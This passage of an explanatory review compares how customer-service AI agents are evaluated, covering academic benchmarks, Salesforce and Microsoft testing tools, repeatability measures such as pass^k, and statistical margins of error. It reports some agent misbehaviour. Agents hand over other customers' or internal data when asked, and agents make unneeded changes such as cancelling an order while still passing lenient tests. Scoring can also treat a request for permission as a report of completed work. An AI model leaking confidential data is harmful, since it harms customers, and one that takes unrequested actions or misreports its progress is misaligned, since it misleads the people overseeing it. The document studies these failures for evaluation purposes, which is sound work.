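Results fell by 19 percentage points for the company that sells to businesses and by 28 for the other. Huang and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 58 percent to 35 percent, but those two figures come from different companies.

The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations to find out why agents failed. In nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed, and in one, the simulated user had given an irrelevant answer. Asking too little therefore seems to be a major cause, though 20 conversations are too few for a precise estimate. A test that labelled each turn as call, ask, refuse or confirm could have measured this without anyone reading the conversations.

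The results do show which kinds of work are hard. In the single-turn version, Gemini scored 83 and 90 percent at the two companies on tasks that follow workflow rules, but only 35 and 36 percent on tasks that involve finding and interpreting text. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because counting shared words can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently.

CRMArena-Pro also scores confidentiality separately. The user asks for another customer's details, internal figures or private company knowledge, and an LLM judge checks whether the agent refuses. The three usual scores could miss a failure to refuse, because an agent can find another customer's order with a valid call and report it accurately.

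With their ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3 percent of these requests. Huang and colleagues then added an explicit instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. In single-turn tests at the company that sells to businesses, refusals rose to 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only to 2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

Huang and colleagues conclude that improving confidentiality reduces task completion. That was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8 to 33.1 percent. But four of the other models lost less than a point, one stayed the same and two improved. The decline was clearer in the multi-turn version, where seven of the nine models did worse and Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 26.1 to 15.1 percent.

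### Comparing an agent with a human expert

In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) of the financial software company Intuit gave each model a real conversation up to the customer's latest message. They then compared the model's next step with the human expert's, which served as the reference. Two of their datasets were public collections of travel and booking conversations. The third was a set of 53 recorded support calls averaging 120 turns each.

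They compared dialogue acts (such as informing, asking or apologising) and the choice of tools, but not the tools' arguments. On the support calls, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.464 for dialogue acts and 0.139 for tool choice. The models they tested also used tools more often than the experts did.

The very low tool score doesn't mean that most of the agent's calls were mistakes. Baidya and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o infer the experts' tool use from what the experts said. When they checked this method on agents' replies, where they knew the real calls, its F1 was 0.748, so the inferred reference contains errors. An expert may also remember something that an agent has to look up, and the agent's sensible lookup would then count against it.

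They also tested whether following the expert's choices would improve GPT-4o's replies. Telling GPT-4o which dialogue acts the expert had used raised an LLM judge's ratings of its replies on the support calls by an average of 22.4 percent. Telling it which tools the expert had chosen raised the ratings by 26.3 percent. A live agent couldn't get this help, because giving it requires knowing what the expert did next. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the low F1 scores that the choice of step affects the reply.

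The study also found that agents copied more of the retrieved text and condensed it less than the experts did, even when instructed to be concise. An accuracy check would miss this difference, since a customer could get a correct answer buried in a long extract from a help article.

### How Salesforce's customers test their agents

Salesforce's *Set Up Testing Criteria* describes a test case with four parts: a message, the expected topic, the expected actions (Salesforce's word for functions) and the expected response. For "Summarize account Acme", the expected actions are finding the record and summarising it, and the expected response is a short description of what the reply should cover.

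The results page shows one pass rate for each of the three parts. According to Salesforce's *Use Test Results to Improve Your Agent*, the topic test passes if the agent used the expected topic, and the action test passes if it used the expected actions. The response test compares meanings, so a reply with different wording can pass.

The standard action test checks only the functions' names, so a builder who wants to check an argument has to add a custom test. Salesforce's *Add Custom Evaluation Criteria to a Test Case* gives an example that checks whether an email's recipient is "Jon". Without a custom test, an agent in the invented shop could look up order 1243 instead of 1234 and still pass the topic and action tests. The response test might catch the mistake, but only if the expected response included a detail such as the delivery date.

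An agent may also pass despite making extra calls. skills.sh's *testing-agentforce*, a copy of testing instructions from Salesforce's research group, says the action test passes if the agent's actions include all the expected ones. If that is right, an agent that looked up an order and also cancelled it could pass a test that expected only the lookup.

A worked example in Salesforce's *View Test Results* shows how the three results can disagree. The user asks the agent to change a contact's email address:

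| Part | Expected | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The default topic | Chose it | Pass |
| Actions | Find the record, extract the new value, update the record | Did the first two | Fail |
| Response | The address has been updated | Asked for permission to update it | Pass |

Salesforce attributes the failed action test to a wrong expectation, since the agent had stopped to ask for confirmation. But the response test should arguably have failed too, because a request for permission doesn't mean the same thing as a report that the work is done. A manager who looked only at response results would think the agent had changed the address.

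Blank cells can also distort the pass rates. A test case needs only a message and one expected result, but Salesforce counts missing values as failures. A builder who leaves the expected topic blank could therefore see a low topic score for an agent that chose the right topic.

These tests score one response at a time. Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Advancing Rapidly… Is Your Testing Strategy Keeping Up?* (2026) announced tests of whole conversations, in which the software plays a customer, such as a frustrated or distracted one, and scores how well the agent resolved the original request. Builders can also write their own scoring criteria, such as a politeness rating from 0 to 5. These features are in the new Testing Center in Agentforce Studio, which Salesforce labels a beta version. The older Testing Center is now called "legacy".

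### How Microsoft's tools score an agent

Microsoft's equivalent product is Microsoft Foundry, known in 2025 as Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* lists nine ways to score an agent, most of which use an LLM judge and need no reference answer. These five come closest to the three jobs:

| Evaluator | What it measures | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Intent resolution (preview) | Whether the agent identified what the user wanted | The score from 1 to 5 reaches a threshold |
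| Tool call accuracy | Whether the agent made the right calls with the right arguments | The score from 1 to 5 reaches a threshold |
| Tool input accuracy | Whether every argument was correct | All arguments meet six strict criteria |
| Tool output utilization | Whether the agent understood and used the results correctly | The judge passes it |
| Task adherence (preview) | Whether the agent followed its instructions, rules and procedures | The judge passes it |

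Microsoft advises against using the preview versions in production. Its example for intent resolution uses a threshold of 3. With a similar threshold for tool calls, an agent could pass with calls that the judge rated imperfect. The tool-input test is stricter and would be the better choice for refunds or payments.

Intent resolution differs from a topic score because the judge can base its verdict on the final answer. In an example from an older version of Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, a reply about the Eiffel Tower's opening hours scores 5 because it is clear, accurate and answers the question fully. An agent that understood the question but found the wrong hours might lose marks for intent, and its developer could then rewrite topic descriptions even though the lookup caused the error.

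Most of these evaluators need no reference, so a company can use them on conversations for which nobody has written the right calls, but it then has to trust the judge's view of what the agent should have done. Microsoft also recommends against using several of the tool evaluators on conversations that include certain built-in tools, such as web search and SharePoint search, which rules them out for many agents that answer questions from company documents.

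A team at Microsoft used a different method for a customer's product-development chatbot. In Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025), a simulated user talks to the agent, and software compares the agent's calls with a reference. The headline score is the average of two kinds of recall:

reliability = (share of expected functions called + share of expected arguments correct) / 2

Suppose the shop's agent calls book_pickup with the wrong order number but gets the other two arguments right. Its reliability is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, although the courier will collect somebody else's order. An unnecessary cancellation wouldn't lower the score, because recall doesn't count extra calls. The team also reports precision, which counts extra functions and arguments, but leaves it out of the reliability score.

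### Which parts does each one score?

| Test or tool | Topic | Function calls | Reply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentArch | No | Functions and arguments | No | The final decision |
| CRMArena-Pro | No | No | Final answer only | Confidentiality |
| The Behavior Gap | No | Choice of tool only | Type, quality and copying | Comparison with human experts |
| Agentforce tests | Yes | Functions; arguments need a custom test | Meaning | Simulated conversations (beta) |
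| Microsoft Foundry | A judge's view of intent | Functions and arguments | Use of results; relevance | Whether the agent followed its instructions |
| Microsoft's chatbot test | No | Functions and arguments | No | Simulated conversations |

Two products can both report "accuracy" for function calls but measure different things. The agent that looked up order 1243 would pass Agentforce's standard action test but should fail Microsoft's test of tool inputs. A company comparing agents from two suppliers would need to run the same test on both, instead of comparing the suppliers' own figures.

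None of the six includes a standard check of the business records after the agent finishes. AgentArch comes closest, because it marks as failed any attempt that includes an unnecessary change.

### Tracing failures in deployed agents

A failure in live use is harder to assign to one job because nobody has written down the right topic, calls and reply in advance. Microsoft describes how the airline Gulf Air used traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did, to group recurring problems. Its developers then investigated whether each problem came from the instructions, a tool, the surrounding software or the test itself. They treated a pattern in the traces as a lead and ran the agent again after making a change.

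Those causes do not correspond one-to-one with the three jobs. A wrong function call might come from a vague instruction or from a fault in the shop's own software, and the function-call score would be the same in both cases. The score narrows the search, but the developer still has to find the cause.

A small Microsoft demonstration shows this kind of diagnosis, although the agent wasn't in production. The agent counted down to public holidays and was supposed to look up the current date every time. At first, it skipped the search when it could supply a date without it. Its developer fixed the missing function calls by changing the instruction from "use tool" to "use Bing Search", and the agent then searched consistently.

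The two studies with more data from real users, CLASSIC and Gillespie and Perry's test of an office assistant, measured only routing, so they can't show how often routing errors caused a live agent to fail a customer. To find out, a company would have to sample failed conversations and have people write the correct topic, calls and reply for each. ServiceNow's *General guidelines for AI agent and agentic workflow evaluation* describes building test sets from agents' logs, which would supply the conversations but not the correct answers.

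## How repeatable are the scores?

Average scores change little when testers repeat a test, but results on individual tasks change more. Over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench, the leading system completed 85.5 percent of tasks on average, but only 78.2 percent in all three rounds. Many published gaps between models are also small enough that they could be due to chance. No published test seems to report repeatability separately for topic identification, function calls and replies.

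### Right on average or right every time

Suppose two agents in the invented shop each handle 80 percent of requests correctly. One always fails on exchanges, which make up a fifth of the requests, and gets everything else right. The other fails at random on one request in five. The shop could avoid the first agent's failures by sending all exchanges to staff, but it couldn't predict which requests the second agent would get wrong.

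In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, a measure that distinguishes these agents. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. With k = 8, the agent that can't do exchanges still scores 80 percent, while the one that fails at random scores 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent.

Testers estimate it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c:

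pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If the agent handles a return correctly in four of five attempts, there are ten ways to choose three attempts, and four of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 for that task is therefore 0.40. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.51, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

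The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several answers and keep one that works. But if an agent sends a customer's refund to the wrong card, the customer isn't helped by the fact that another attempt would have succeeded.

On *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25 percent. Those figures are from 2024, and newer agents do better. Many studies still don't measure repeatability, and according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), they often report only an average success rate from a single run.

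### Three rounds of the same test

Banerjee and colleagues ran all 16 systems on CRM-Agent-Bench three times. Here are six of them:

| System | Average success | Succeeded all three times | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 74.8% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% | 56.3% |
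| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 30.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 65.0% | 55.0% | 27.5% |

The last column is the average cubed, which is the score we would expect if every task were equally hard and attempts were independent. All six systems scored much higher, so their failures must cluster on particular tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when attempts share a hidden source of variation, such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least the average success rate to the power of k.

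Gemini's failures are strongly clustered. The published counts imply that between 30 and 60 of the 555 tasks failed in all three rounds, whereas only about two would have if every task had been equally likely to fail. A developer could learn a lot from reading the conversations for those tasks, since something about the task, the agent or the test's checks goes wrong every time.

Chance still affects the results. Gemini passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Across the three rounds, between 61 and 91 tasks had mixed results.

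Systems can also rank differently by average score than by pass^3. Claude Opus 5 ranked second by average but sixth by pass^3, although it was only ten tasks behind second place. Nemotron Super had a higher average than Nemotron Lightning, but there were fewer tasks that it completed in all three rounds.

Each system's average score was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.1 points across the three rounds. That variation is still enough to reorder systems with similar scores. GPT-5.5, for example, moved from joint fifth to joint second, then third.

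In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from the airline part of *τ-bench* and from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in its choice of words. Results still varied, so a temperature of zero doesn't make an agent repeatable.

They score consistency separately from success:

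outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the score needs to be reported alongside accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them, which could matter to a shop that requires an identity check before a refund.

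### Changing the simulated customer

In a simulated-user test, the customer is another possible source of variation. Banerjee and colleagues ran six agents for three rounds with GPT-6 Luna as the customer and three with Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how far the average moved when Haiku replaced Luna, and how often the verdict on the same task changed:

| Agent | Change in average (points) | Verdicts changed between simulators | Changed between repeats with Luna | Changed between repeats with Haiku |
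|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.12 | 6.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +0.42 | 8.5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.18 | 9.1% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.12 | 10.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.62 | 12.9% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.98 | 13.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Most of these verdicts would probably have changed if the same test had been repeated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, switching the model that played the customer changed 10.1 percent of verdicts, but repeating the test with Luna changed 9.5 percent. The choice of customer model seems to matter more for the two Claude agents, which also had the largest gains when a Claude model played the customer. This could mean that models from the same company work better together, but the 95 percent intervals for all six changes include zero.

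The simulator had a clearer effect on how much text the agents processed, which affects the cost of a test. With Haiku as the customer, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 37 percent more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), while Claude Sonnet 5 used 14 percent fewer. Both customers were language models, so the comparison can't show how much the scores would change with real people.

### When is a gap between two models real?

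Even an agent that behaved identically every time would get a different score on a different set of questions. For an accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

On Salesforce's older CRM Agent Benchmark, the company's best model scored 0.79 on function calls, and its version of Mixtral trained on filtered records scored 0.75. Zhang and colleagues don't report margins of error, repeated runs or the exact number of questions. If we assume 300 questions, the 95% margin of error on 0.79 is 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 300), or about 0.05. The margin on the difference between the two models is about 0.07, because both scores are uncertain, so the gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. That margin would shrink to 0.04 with about 850 questions per model.

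If the call score covers only some of the questions, its margin is wider still, and would be 0.08 with 100 questions. The benchmark's larger differences are more reliable. Training on raw records cut Mixtral's call accuracy from 0.65 to 0.44, a drop far bigger than the margin of about 0.08 for a difference between two scores on 300 questions.

Both models presumably answered the same questions, so Salesforce could compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong. A gap of 0.04 on 300 questions is 12 questions, but the published averages don't show how those disagreements split. If the higher-scoring model got 12 right that the other missed, and missed none that the other got right, the gap would be very unlikely to be chance. If the split was 40 to 28, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

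Banerjee and colleagues made this kind of paired comparison for the top two systems in their original ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 50 tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed, and Opus passed 45 that Gemini failed. Gemini led by 0.90 points (95 percent interval −2.52 to +4.32), so the first round alone doesn't show which system is better.

Gemini also finished ahead in the next two rounds, by 3.24 and 2.55 points, which makes it less likely that its lead came from a lucky run. But all three rounds used the same 555 tasks, so they don't show whether Gemini would also lead on different ones.

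Testers can apply the same method to repeatability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every run, then compares the results task by task between two settings. This can show whether a change made an agent more dependable even if its average success rate barely changed.

### Rewording requests and adding functions

Customers word the same request differently, and businesses add functions to their agents over time. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested the effects of both on 200 BFCL requests. In one test, a language model reworded each request without changing its meaning. In a separate test, they kept the original wording but added about three related functions to each request's function list.

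Rewording lowered the nine models' scores by between 7 and 17.5 points, but most of that drop seems to come from how the answers were marked. One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reworded version said "Miami,FL". Models passed "Miami, FL" as the location, which is correct but wasn't on the list of accepted values. Between 70 and 90 percent of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched values, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame the marking for most of the failures. Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70 to 90 percent of those 35 were acceptable values, about 4 to 11 real errors would remain, so rewording may have done this model little or no harm.

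Adding related functions lowered scores less, by 1 to 7.5 points, but the resulting errors were more often real. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one agent fetched the whole league table instead of using the function that looks up a single team. A few requests that had failed before also succeeded with the longer list of functions, which suggests some of the changes were random.

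Added functions also caused most of the new errors in a test of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed arguments, added out-of-date examples to descriptions and put distracting functions on the list. Together, these changes broke 45 previously correct calls on 200 BFCL requests. Changing only the descriptions or the argument names was less harmful.

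Asking the model again without further information raised its score only from 59 to 61 percent. The temperature was zero, so the second attempt would usually have repeated the first. A repair system that gave the model the errors in an invalid call brought the score to 79.5 percent in the same comparison. In the main run, all 45 broken calls were invalid or incomplete, so software could detect them by checking against the schema.

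Zheng and colleagues found larger effects when they changed other parts of the process. Their seven models averaged 97.9 percent on unaltered tasks, 91.8 percent with altered function names or descriptions, and 77.3 percent with altered requests. The last figure doesn't measure rewording alone, because some of those requests were vague or contradictory. The average fell to 45.5 percent when the function's result was incomplete, corrupted or mixed with competing information. Some of these tasks were unfair because the result no longer contained the answer. But a person could recover at least part of the answer in 68 percent of a sample of 60 tasks with missing evidence, while the best model succeeded on 28 percent of tasks of this kind.

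Models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording, as Rabanser and colleagues found using five paraphrases of each task. A test that uses only one wording could therefore favour one model over another. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that giving models tools can make comparisons with tool-free reasoning more sensitive to wording, and recommends testing several wordings. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a function's description could drastically increase how often models chose that function over competing ones, so a shop that rewrites one description should retest the competing functions.

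### Are topics, calls and replies equally repeatable?

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to tell how repeatable each score is. Banerjee and colleagues report repeated results only for strict success, so when a task passes once and fails once, the failure might be due to a missing call, a bad reply or both. Zhang and colleagues publish all three scores but no repeated results.

The closest match is *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which separately measures whether an agent repeats its sequence of functions, its arguments and its final output, and records where two runs diverge. It doesn't measure topics. It compares runs with each other rather than with a reference, so an agent that looked up order 1243 instead of 1234 every time would have perfectly consistent arguments.

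A tester could fill the gap by running the same messages several times and calculating pass^k for each part. Suppose the shop's agent gets 80 percent of its calls right on average. If its pass^3 for calls is also 80 percent, the same requests fail every time, and clearer schemas might fix those failures. If it is close to 51 percent, different requests fail on different runs, and the shop would do better to check each call before running it.

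An LLM judge can give the same reply different grades, so each saved reply needs to be graded more than once to show how much of the change in a reply score comes from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* measured this for agents that work with images. When the judge graded identical transcripts three times, the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Running the agents again from scratch gave 1.21 and 0.70 points, though GPT-5.4 used a different setup in that test. These figures are rough, with only three runs each, but they suggest that the judge can cause about as much variation as the agent.
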